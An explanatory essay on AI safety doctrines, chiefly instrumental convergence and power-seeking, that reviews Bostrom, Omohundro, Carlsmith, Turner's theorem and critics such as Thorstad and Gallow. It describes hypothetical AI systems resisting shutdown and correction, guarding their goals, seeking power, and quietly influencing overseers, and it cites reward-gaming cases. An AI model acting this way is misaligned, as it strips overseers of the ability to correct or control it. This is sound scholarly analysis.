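# How ambiguous AI safety doctrines lead to opposed policies

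## What the doctrines claim and how a claim becomes a policy

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its theory rests on a few general claims about how advanced AI systems would behave. The best known, instrumental convergence, is the claim that agents with very different aims will seek many of the same means, such as survival, resources and power. It is usually paired with the claim that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, meaning roughly that they will act to bring about particular outcomes. Together, the two claims support a warning that AI systems might one day take power from humanity and keep it. Such claims work as doctrines because a movement treats them as settled, repeats them in familiar wording with familiar examples, and draws conclusions from them about what governments and companies should do.

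The same warning about AI can lead to conflicting conclusions about what to do. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) condenses years of conversation among people who fear extinction from AI into a short comic dialogue. Some speakers say AI might kill everyone, so someone should design a perfectly good super-AI to prevent it. They work on this for 15 years and give up. Others, who have heard the same warning, ask whether people should try to stop the dangerous AI from being built.

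Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named instrumental convergence in 2012, argues in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field) is often worth even a high probability of catastrophe. According to the abstract, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2026), the best course under many assumptions is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom greatly influenced him, but he fears dying in an AI apocalypse before he turns 65 and finds this position abhorrent.

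Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote one of the leading versions of the argument from power-seeking, holds views that others treat as incompatible. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was about to start work at Anthropic. He also gave a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future, and supported the right kind of global prohibition on superintelligence until people understand far better how to build it safely.

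### Agents, goals and misalignment

In this literature, an agent is a system that pursues objectives using some model of the world. People are the standard example. If a woman buys a plane ticket to visit her sister in New York, the visit is a final goal, which she pursues for its own sake, and the ticket is an instrumental goal, which she pursues because it helps her make the visit. Researchers disagree about what a machine must be like to count as having goals.

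Misalignment means that a system has goals or behaviour that its developers or users did not intend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, narrows this to unintended behaviour caused by a problem with the system's objectives. Under this definition, a program that competently pursues something its designers never wanted is misaligned, while a trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent. Carlsmith likens the first to an employee who steals from the company and the second to one who gives a bad presentation.

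The word "misaligned" covers a wide range of severity. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that if the word means having undesirable goals, a system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned. So two people can agree that future systems will be misaligned even if one has a mild bias in mind and the other a coup.

### The first statements of instrumental convergence

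In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. His example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture presenting the paper, he warned that unless its makers design it very carefully, such a robot will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources.

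The argument assumes a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A sufficiently powerful system can change its own software or hardware, and it has a reason to improve itself because a better algorithm helps at every later moment. It also has a reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because they waste resources. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This agent would drive in circles and never end up better off. He relies on the expected utility theorem from economics, and in his account of it, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way must behave as if it gave every outcome a numerical value and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average.

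The drives follow from such an agent's goal. It has reason to protect that goal from change, because a later version with a different goal would not pursue the present one, and to avoid destruction, because it could no longer play chess. It also has reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. The goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

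Omohundro expected these drives in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", yet he defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The first phrase makes the drives sound inevitable, but the definition leaves room for engineers to prevent them. In the talk, Omohundro thought it hopeless to keep such systems from improving themselves and concluded that their makers should take great care over how the systems behave. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that he had expected audiences to respond by working out how to design safe systems, but some listeners stood up and shouted at him.

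Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis and paired it with a related claim. The thesis is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal might be. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could be superhuman at these and care only about calculating the digits of pi. If this is right, a machine's intelligence does not guarantee that it will be kind. The thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a machine an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

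Orthogonality on its own makes a superintelligent machine hard to predict, because its goal could be almost anything. Bostrom offers instrumental convergence as a way to predict some of its behaviour without knowing the goal. Certain things, he argues, would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

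- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unchanged
- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- more resources

Bostrom's paper states this claim at different strengths, so a reader can quote it in support of a mild version or an alarming one. In the abstract, sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of goals "will pursue" similar intermediate goals. In the body, "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to do so, and in the formal statement, "many" are. Bostrom writes that agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would still care about it "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. In the conclusion, he writes that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi has a reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself if it can. He also grants that rivals with similar powers could qualify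 his examples in ways nobody yet fully understands.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Omohundro and Bostrom gave reasons to be wary of powerful agents. Neither laid out, premise by premise, why such agents would in fact come to exist and take over. Carlsmith did so in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And their picture of the world is good enough to represent what gaining or losing power would do for those objectives. The premises, with the short labels that Thorstad gave them, predict that by 2070:

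1. **Possibility.** Building such systems will become possible and affordable.
2. **Incentives.** People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking.** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage.
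5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** That outcome will amount to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, starting with about 65 percent for the first. His overall estimate in April 2021 was about 5 percent, and he raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. He described the figures as subjective and unstable.

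The first two premises concern goal-directed systems, because the systems they describe are planners by definition. Carlsmith concedes that many useful tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, do not seem to need this kind of planning. He still expects planners, mainly because planning looks very useful for much of what people want machines to do. He writes that it would be a substantial comfort if planning turned out not to be uniquely useful.

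The third and fourth premises rest on instrumental convergence. Power helps with so many goals that it is hard to find useful ones for which it would not help, so a system with faulty goals has a reason to seek it. Carlsmith's version is narrower than Bostrom's. It covers only systems that already plan, with an understanding of power, in pursuit of faulty objectives, and it predicts that they will "in general and by default" seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. He treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For example, an AI in charge of an electricity grid might scheme to send all the electricity to one town but never consider gaining control of anything else. Training might produce such systems, though Carlsmith suspects this would be delicate. Thorstad objects that the argument needs a strong version of instrumental convergence to reach disempowerment,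 and that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish one.

All six premises are forecasts and none concerns what anyone should do, so someone could accept them all and still have no policy. Carlsmith expressly left aside which interventions could lower the risk.

### Wording, reading and bridging premises

A doctrine starts as a wording, such as "advanced AI will seek power". A listener interprets the wording as a definite claim, which is the listener's reading of the doctrine. The listener then combines that reading with bridging premises, which are further beliefs about facts or values, to arrive at a policy.

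Suppose the water authority tells a village, "The river floods here." One resident takes this to mean water covers the low meadow most springs, so she wants to move the cows in March. Her neighbour takes it to mean water will one day come through the houses, so he wants to build an embankment. They disagree about what the statement means, and a call to the authority could settle it.

Suppose both of them take the warning to mean that water will reach the houses. He still wants the embankment. She wants everyone to move uphill, because she doubts that any embankment the village can afford would hold. An old man agrees with her about embankments but would rather risk the flood than leave his home. The telephone call would no longer help, since they already agree on what the authority meant. The first two disagree about what will work, and the old man disagrees with both about what is worth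 the risk. Beliefs about the flood's probability are also bridging premises, since people can have the same flood in mind and still disagree widely about how likely it is.

No authority can clarify what the AI doctrines mean, and Bostrom's own sentences support more than one reading. But many disputes about AI policy would continue even if the risk were stated perfectly clearly. Carlsmith gives a numerical example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Two countries can race to build superintelligence or go slowly. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 percent, and the rival shapes whatever world survives. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent. A leader who expects the rival to rush has a strong case for rushing too, since building it first lowers the risk by ten points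 and leads to a better world if humanity survives. A leader who expects the rival to hold back would raise the risk from 10 percent to 50 by rushing. The figures are invented, but they show that two leaders who agree about the risk from AI can favour opposite policies because they expect a rival government to act differently.

Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of disagreement from disbelief in the danger. Someone who thinks it silly to worry about losing control of AI will also think burdensome precautions are silly. Someone who takes the danger seriously can still oppose a particular scheme of restraint because it would concentrate power in too few hands or give authoritarian governments the lead. People who take the danger seriously can also disagree about what is feasible. In an essay published by AI Impacts, Grace complains that people who worry about AI treat the enormous difficulty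 of making it safe as a reason for enormous effort, but don't respond the same way to the difficulty of slowing it down. She doubts that slowing it down is much harder than making it safe.

Different values can also lead to opposed policies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, judging the timing of superintelligence by what it does for people who already exist. Those people will die anyway without a great medical advance, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations could accept his probabilities and still oppose going ahead. In a note to the online version, Bostrom says that he had also planned to analyse timing from the impersonal standpoint, which aims to minimise existential risk, and that other important factors would affect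 which timeline is best all things considered.

Two parties can find out whether they disagree about what instrumental convergence means or about the bridging premises that connect it to a policy by each restating the doctrine without its usual wording, saying which systems would seek power, how much, and under what conditions. If the restatements differ, clearer language and evidence about AI systems may narrow the gap. If they match, the parties need to argue about rivals, treaties, engineering or values, and clarifying the doctrine won't help. Many disputes involve both kinds of disagreement, so the rest of the text treats them separately.

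## Three claims under the name of instrumental convergence

Bostrom's formal statement of instrumental convergence is a single sentence that moves from what would help agents to what they are likely to do. Thorstad treats these as two separate claims. A warning that AI could take over also needs a claim about how far agents will go, which Bostrom's sentence does not contain. That makes three claims:

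- The usefulness claim: certain means would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- The pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- The catastrophe claim: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, permanently disempowers humanity.

Thorstad calls these claims Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. People who hold the strong reading of instrumental convergence claim that catastrophic pursuit is the default outcome. Those who hold weaker readings claim only that instrumental goals are useful, or that some systems will pursue them to some degree.

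### Why each step needs its own argument

Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The usefulness claim is about individual goals, while the pursuit claim is about agents, which may have several goals and refuse to sacrifice the rest to advance one. Anyone who infers the pursuit claim from the usefulness claim must therefore show that nothing else the agent values will restrain it.

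The example also shows the difference between pursuing something and pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad pursues money, and writes that he very much hopes to be paid every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. People expect they would fail to get such control, but most also find world domination unappealing. So a finding that AI systems seek some power would not settle whether they would seek permanent control over humanity.

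An agent without scruples may still not pursue something useful if it would have to give up too much to get it. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might fail anyway. Some people have answered that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and technology so easily that it would go ahead. Gallow replies that what an agent minds giving up depends on what it wants, so anyone who says it would give up little has already assumed something about its desires. His reply answers only part of the objection, because greater ability would reduce the chance of failure whatever the agent wants, even though it would not change what the agent minds giving up.

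Gallow also warns against the common phrase that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources. It can mean that resources would be useful to the AI if it had them, or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. The first claim is much easier to defend, but only the second predicts behaviour. A speaker who uses the phrase can argue for the first and conclude the second without noticing.

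Even the claim that power is useful depends on what "power" means. If it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and with no downside, power is useful by definition. Gallow observes that birthday candles with no downside are useful in the same sense, but nobody expects robots to hoard them. If "power" means having more options, it is not always useful, because a longer menu takes longer to read and other people can resent someone who has more choices than they do.

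### How the wording drifts

Later authors have restated Bostrom's thesis in weaker and stronger terms. Thorstad collects three papers that define it only in terms of usefulness. In one of them, Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe it as the claim that subgoals such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown "are useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals". This definition contains no prediction about any agent. According to Thorstad, authors who define the thesis this way then assume or argue that agents will therefore pursue those subgoals.

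Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, describes the same thesis as suggesting that certain values "will arise" in sufficiently advanced AI systems because they would be useful. This description omits Bostrom's qualifiers "likely" and "many". Johnston also credits Omohundro with convincing many people in the field that dangerous drives would emerge spontaneously in powerful AIs, but omits Omohundro's condition that they appear unless someone counteracts them.

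The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put the claim even more strongly, writing that we should expect "any sufficiently intelligent organism" to develop such goals. Svarc quotes and criticises this passage in *Defending Alignment*. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) writes that sufficiently capable goal-directed agents converge on a common set of sub-goals "whatever their terminal goal". Directly below, he quotes Bostrom's more cautious sentence as the precise statement of the same thesis. Clark carefully distinguishes most goals from all goals elsewhere in the paper, so general carelessness can't explain the stronger wording here.

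Readers can cite Bostrom both for the first wording of the doctrine, that power is useful, and for Cappelen and colleagues' wording, that anything intelligent enough will want power. Bostrom also reached a strong conclusion himself, writing in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that one could begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Gallow notes that Bostrom never set the argument out in full and flagged most of his claims as speculative.

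### The power-seeking theorem

Some researchers have tried to replace the verbal arguments with proofs. The best-known proof comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), and most later theorems build on their model.

In the model, the world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, moves to a state and collects the reward attached to it. Later rewards count for less. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state, and the agent always takes the course that brings the greatest total.

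Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. Suppose nobody knows which list of rewards the agent has. For each possible list, work out the most the agent could collect starting from that state, and then take the average. In symbols:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of the best course of action from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over the possible lists. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

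They also use "most goals" in a special sense. For any beliefs about which rewards the agent has, the rewards can be shuffled among the states in every possible way. One state comes out ahead of another for "most goals" if at least as many of these shuffles favour it as favour the other.

Turner and colleagues prove that, for most goals, one state gives an agent at least as much power as another if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of the other's. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best action, provided that the agent has no other way of reaching either set. An agent that is shut down stays shut down, while one that stays on usually has several possible futures. So for most goals, in their sense, the agent does better by staying on.

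To see how the counting works, suppose a machine can shut down, or stay on and go to a workshop or a library. Each outcome takes one step to reach and is permanent. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes.

| Shutdown | Workshop | Library | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
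| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Staying on is best in four of the six orderings. It also gives the machine more power. A machine whose only future is shutdown has a power of 2, the average of the three rewards. A machine that can still choose between the workshop and the library has a power of about 2.67, the average of the larger of their two rewards. If staying on were the only way to reach nine places instead of two, shutdown would have the top reward in one ordering out of ten, and staying on would be best in the rest.

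Nothing here depends on what a workshop or a library is like. The result comes entirely from counting places.

### When goals come from training

The table treats all six orderings as equally likely, but developers train systems towards some goals and away from others. If training makes it 90 percent likely that a machine ranks shutdown first when its operator asks it to stop, the probability that staying on is best is only 10 percent. Adding more places to go would not change that probability if training still made the machine 90 percent likely to rank shutdown first. But a machine rewarded only for work it does in the workshop might rank the workshop first 99 times in 100, and staying on would then be best more often than it is in the table.

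The theorem remains true in the 90 percent case because most ways of shuffling the labels favour staying on. The 90 percent could go to shutdown, the workshop or the library, and in four of the six shuffles it goes to the workshop or the library, where the machine is still on. But the developers built a machine that usually prefers to shut down, rather than picking a shuffle at random.

Thorstad similarly objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles in which he commits a crime, but it does little to raise the chance that he would have turned out a criminal. A defender of the theorem could say that he was lucky, and that a slightly different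 upbringing would have swapped his values. Thorstad finds this implausible in his own case and no more plausible for a superintelligence with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data. His answer relies on training going fairly well, which Turner and colleagues do not model, so the theorem cannot settle the dispute.

Another of Thorstad's objections uses the counting method to reach the opposite result. He replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland. The machine can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states in the small case, with the workshop and the library outside it, the top reward falls inside Dreamland in eight orderings out of ten, so for most goals the machine does best by entering Dreamland.

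If Turner and colleagues accept this result, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless. Turner and colleagues could instead answer that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and would value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that answer, but it means that the number of states no longer matters, so shutdown being a single state is no longer a reason to expect agents to avoid it. A defender could add that the world outside offers outcomes that differ in ways agents are likely to care about. This is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about what agents care about, which the counting argument was supposed to do without.

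The theorem is also much weaker than the catastrophe claim, because it concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that power in their sense is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals. An agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

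Clark summarises two later theorems that relax some of the assumptions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the result from perfectly optimal agents to a broad class of decision-makers whose objectives someone could change, though it still concerns tendencies across many goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) dealt with training more directly by considering only goals compatible with what a system learned in training. They argued that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is the best reply to the complaint about random shuffles, because it considers only goals that training could have produced. Clark notes, however, that the result is analytic. It assumes that the trained system has acquired some goal consistent with its training, and no experiment supports that assumption.

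Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, has since argued that convergence depends on an AI's psychology, by which he means anything that affects how the AI picks its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and way of searching for plans. Some people in AI safety argue that the danger lies in the task itself, because most plans for achieving something extremely hard, such as inventing a way to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, would kill everyone. Turner answers that the world determines which plans are available and how much success an AI would give up by sticking to safe ones, but whether the AI accepts that loss depends on how it chooses. For example, an AI that refuses to lie and an AI that hates people would settle on different plans for the same task.

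Turner's opponents can reply that counting plans may still give a good first explanation. Gas spreads evenly between two connected containers because nearly all arrangements of its particles are close to even, although in principle someone could sort the particles. Whether training picks plans that randomly is an empirical question. Turner does not conclude that advanced AI is safe, and he leaves open the possibility that training a system hard for success tends to make it choose dangerous plans.

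### An agent with random desires

Gallow tests Bostrom's argument on terms that favour Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who, like Omohundro's agent, always maximises expected utility. He assumes that she has desires, although he thinks it fair to doubt that an intelligent machine must have any. He also treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires, although he grants that training her for a task might well make her want to do it. If her desires are random in this way, we have no reason to expect one possible world to satisfy her better than another, and knowing how much she would like one world doesn't help us predict how much she would like any other.

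If Sia's desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, however different. For example, she is as likely to prefer making a man tea as killing him.

Biases appear when there are more options or several stages. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act has one certain outcome, that outcome may be the one she wants most, whereas the value of an act that might lead to any of a hundred outcomes averages out near the middle. In an example with three options, Gallow finds that Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent, instead of the one third each that no bias would give.

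Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them in many decisions. Suppose she can keep her present desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead her to take the first prize. Keeping her desires lets her choose the better of two outcomes instead of leaving her with just one. If her liking for each of the three outcomes comes from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice in two cases out of three.

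For the same reason, Sia leans towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose from tomorrow's prizes. She is likely to wait, because the best of tomorrow's prizes is likely to be better than today's single prize. This is close to Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a preference for having further choices can work against survival. An agent called Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If Sia settles on a complete plan at the start, she is much more likely to pull the trigger than to play safe, because most of the available plans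 begin with pulling the trigger.

Gallow's results differ from the usual account partly because he lets Sia care about what she does as well as what she ends up with. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to repurpose humanity's atoms. Gallow notes that formal work on convergence, including that of Turner and colleagues, often starts from a model that leaves out such preferences.

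He also insists that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either number. So Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being at all likely to do either.

Clark's argument does not depend on how Sia's desires are drawn. Suppose a machine has a goal that takes time to achieve, and people can switch it off or change the goal. Any chance that they will do so lowers the expected achievement of the goal, so the machine has a reason to reduce that chance, whatever the goal is. This is a good argument that the machine has a reason to resist interference, and Gallow's finding about keeping desires supports it. But Clark grants that he has shown only the direction of the incentive, not its size, which gives "an incentive, not a prediction".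 He also limits the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no benefit in correction. Agents unsure of their objectives could, under certain conditions, prefer to let people overrule them.

### Does a rational agent protect its goals?

Critics have also attacked goal preservation, the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow partly confirms. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals as a means of achieving them. It distinguishes means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). It argues that an agent does not, by abandoning a goal, fail to take a means required for any goal it has.

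Suppose a woman wants to learn Greek and someone offers her a pill that will remove the wish. If she takes it, she won't later be neglecting a goal she still has, because she will no longer want to learn Greek. She might be foolish to give up Greek, but that would be a mistake about which ends to have. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about means, so on this view it gives her no reason to refuse the pill.

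An obvious reply is that the woman still wants to learn Greek when she reaches for the pill, and she can foresee that swallowing it means she will never learn it. Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about the agent before the change, when it judges the change by the goal it still has. Gallow's Sia also judges by her current desires. The objection therefore succeeds only if a rational agent may give up its desire for an outcome even when the outcome depends on keeping that desire. Philosophers can dispute this about rational agents in general. It matters less for predicting how machines will behave, because developers could build a system that guards its current goal whether or not rationality requires it to.

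### How much power is enough?

The catastrophe claim holds only if agents want a great deal of power. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to say that acquiring extreme resources "promotes" almost any goal. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition is incomplete without a baseline for comparison.

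Doing nothing is a poor baseline for judging whether an action promotes a goal. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job if and only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, yet it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does. Comparing an action with whatever Artie would do otherwise also fails. Suppose that writing to the department chair and writing to the dean would each guarantee the job, and that Artie would write to the dean if he did not write to the chair. Writing to the chair would then count as no help. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative.

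This leaves two comparisons to consider in Bostrom's argument. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but an agent would act dangerously for that reason only if those were its only two options. It would be dangerous if almost every agent had reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but for many goals the difference doesn't matter. Sharadin, for example, can buy a stick of gum at the corner store as easily with one dollar as with a million.

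A defender can point to other goals. Bostrom's machine for calculating the digits of pi can always use more hardware. Extra resources might make even a modest goal slightly more secure, and on Sharadin's account a gain that small still counts as promoting the goal. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to expect a large share of a superintelligence's goals to need extreme resources. He adds that anyone who claims to know its goals can no longer argue from ignorance of them, as Bostrom set out to do. He also thinks that such reasons to acquire resources are usually extremely weak. A tiny gain in security would matter only to a system that cared about nothing else, and an agent might easily have stronger reasons to act otherwise.

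Whether such systems are likely depends on how badly developers' aims could go wrong. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. A system might treat the disempowerment of humanity as far less bad than it is, or it might value some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh that disempowerment. He discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and within weeks gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments.

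Small versions of such mistakes have happened. Researchers rewarded one system for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another experiment, a system trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad grants that such errors may go undetected, but he finds none nearly as severe as the catastrophe claim requires, and many involve very simple systems. He put Russell's plan to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of safety, because it shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan but reveals little about what a far more powerful system would do with real laboratories.

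### From conflict to destruction

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that AI systems will come to have goals that conflict with human goals, and that instrumental convergence gives them a further reason to seek power at humanity's expense. Svarc objects that AI systems could conflict with humanity without destroying it. Nation-states also make long-term plans, favour some people over others and come into conflict with many. If someone claimed that a sufficiently powerful state would destroy humanity, we would ask how it would do so and why it would want to.

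Svarc illustrates the point about degree with a father, who needs some power to look after his children but would not always benefit from gaining more. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues need a much stronger thesis than Bostrom's. They need to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an AI's best chance, all things considered, of achieving everything it wants, even if that means destroying humanity. He finds this much less plausible, partly because more capable agents may also have more varied goals, which might include avoiding violence or deferring to people.

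Cappelen and colleagues reply that states keep the peace partly because each fears what the others could do to it. Deterrence requires some balance of strength, and humanity might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also think that over thousands of years, states, too, pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe.

The point about deterrence explains why a powerful AI might face little resistance, but not why it would want to act against people, so the dispute still depends on what the AI values. Once deterrence had gone, an AI that gave no weight to people might act against them for a small advantage, while one that gave them some weight might leave them alone even though they could not fight back.

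Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the way people treat AI systems could give those systems a motive. If people constantly destroy and replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals, a desire for survival or power becomes more likely to end in catastrophe. They divide the question into three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that humanity treats it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. They cite Gallow's results and accept that exactly how strong instrumental convergence is remains under investigation. They say they never meant the argument as a proof. In their view, it only has to lower the probability that people will succeed in aligning AI with human values by a few percentage points, alongside other considerations such as scheming by current models in tests. Svarc had asked whether the argument seriously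 challenges the belief that AI will not want to destroy humanity. Their claim about a few percentage points is much weaker than the strong reading.

Clark describes how people could lose control without anyone coming to harm. A system that correctly aims at human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, since that would defeat its goal. It could still have a reason to influence the few people with the authority to overrule it, so that they never do. Humanity would keep its comforts and its formal right to intervene but could no longer exercise that right. Clark's argument therefore doesn't need the account of destruction that Svarc demands. It does depend on Clark's assumption that the system places no value on correction, and on the system finding a way to influence its overseers whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

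### Where the three claims stand

The usefulness claim is well supported if it means that an agent whose goals take time and means to achieve is better off with some power or resources than with none. That doesn't mean more is always better, because many goals need only a moderate amount.

Turner and colleagues have proved a version of the pursuit claim for idealised agents. The proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly in a finite world, that its goals consist of rewards attached to states, and that staying on opens up a larger set of futures than shutdown does. "Most goals" here means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Gallow finds that random desires bias an agent towards keeping its options open and, in many decisions, towards keeping its desires, but create no general bias towards survival or resources. No theorem shows how often the pursuit claim holds for the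 systems that developers train, since that depends on which goals training makes likely.

Nobody has established the catastrophe claim. It would be much easier to defend for systems that had open-ended goals, gave little or no weight to what happened to people, and could take power with little effort and little risk of failure. The critics have not shown that developers will avoid building such systems, but anyone who relies on the strong reading has to argue that these conditions hold, based on how people build, train and use AI systems.

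## What it means to say that an AI system has goals

Instrumental convergence is a doctrine about agents with goals, so it does not apply to a system that has none. "Goal-directed" has at least four meanings in this debate, and a system can qualify under one and fail under another:

- The predictive sense: people can usefully predict what the system will do by treating it as though it had goals.
- The maximising sense: the system acts as though it gave every outcome a numerical value, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility.
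- The internal sense: the system contains a representation of a goal and uses it to make plans.
- The persistent sense: the system keeps working towards an outcome in different settings and finds ways around obstacles.

The predictive sense comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having goals. A chess player can predict that a computer will take her undefended queen by assuming that it "wants" to win, without knowing anything about its code.

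A thermostat barely qualifies as having goals. We can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but we can do so just as easily from its wiring. It counts as a maximiser because it acts as though it valued 20 degrees above any other temperature. It stores a target but makes no plans. It will switch the heating on in any weather for years, but if the boiler breaks, it does nothing to get it repaired.

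An ordinary chess program has a much better claim to having a goal. Hardly anyone could work out its moves from the code, so ascribing a goal to it is very useful for predicting them. It scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores, which is planning towards a represented goal and close to maximising. If its opponent blocks one attack, it looks for another. But it will do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it, because it models only the game. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off, would also need a model of the world beyond the board and a goal that depends on that world.

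Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru. She can predict the answer by assuming either that the chatbot is trying to help or that it produces the kind of text its training rewarded. Someone could describe any reply as maximising something, and the reply does not show whether a represented goal produced it. The chatbot is clearly not persistent, because it stops once it has answered and never checks whether she understood.

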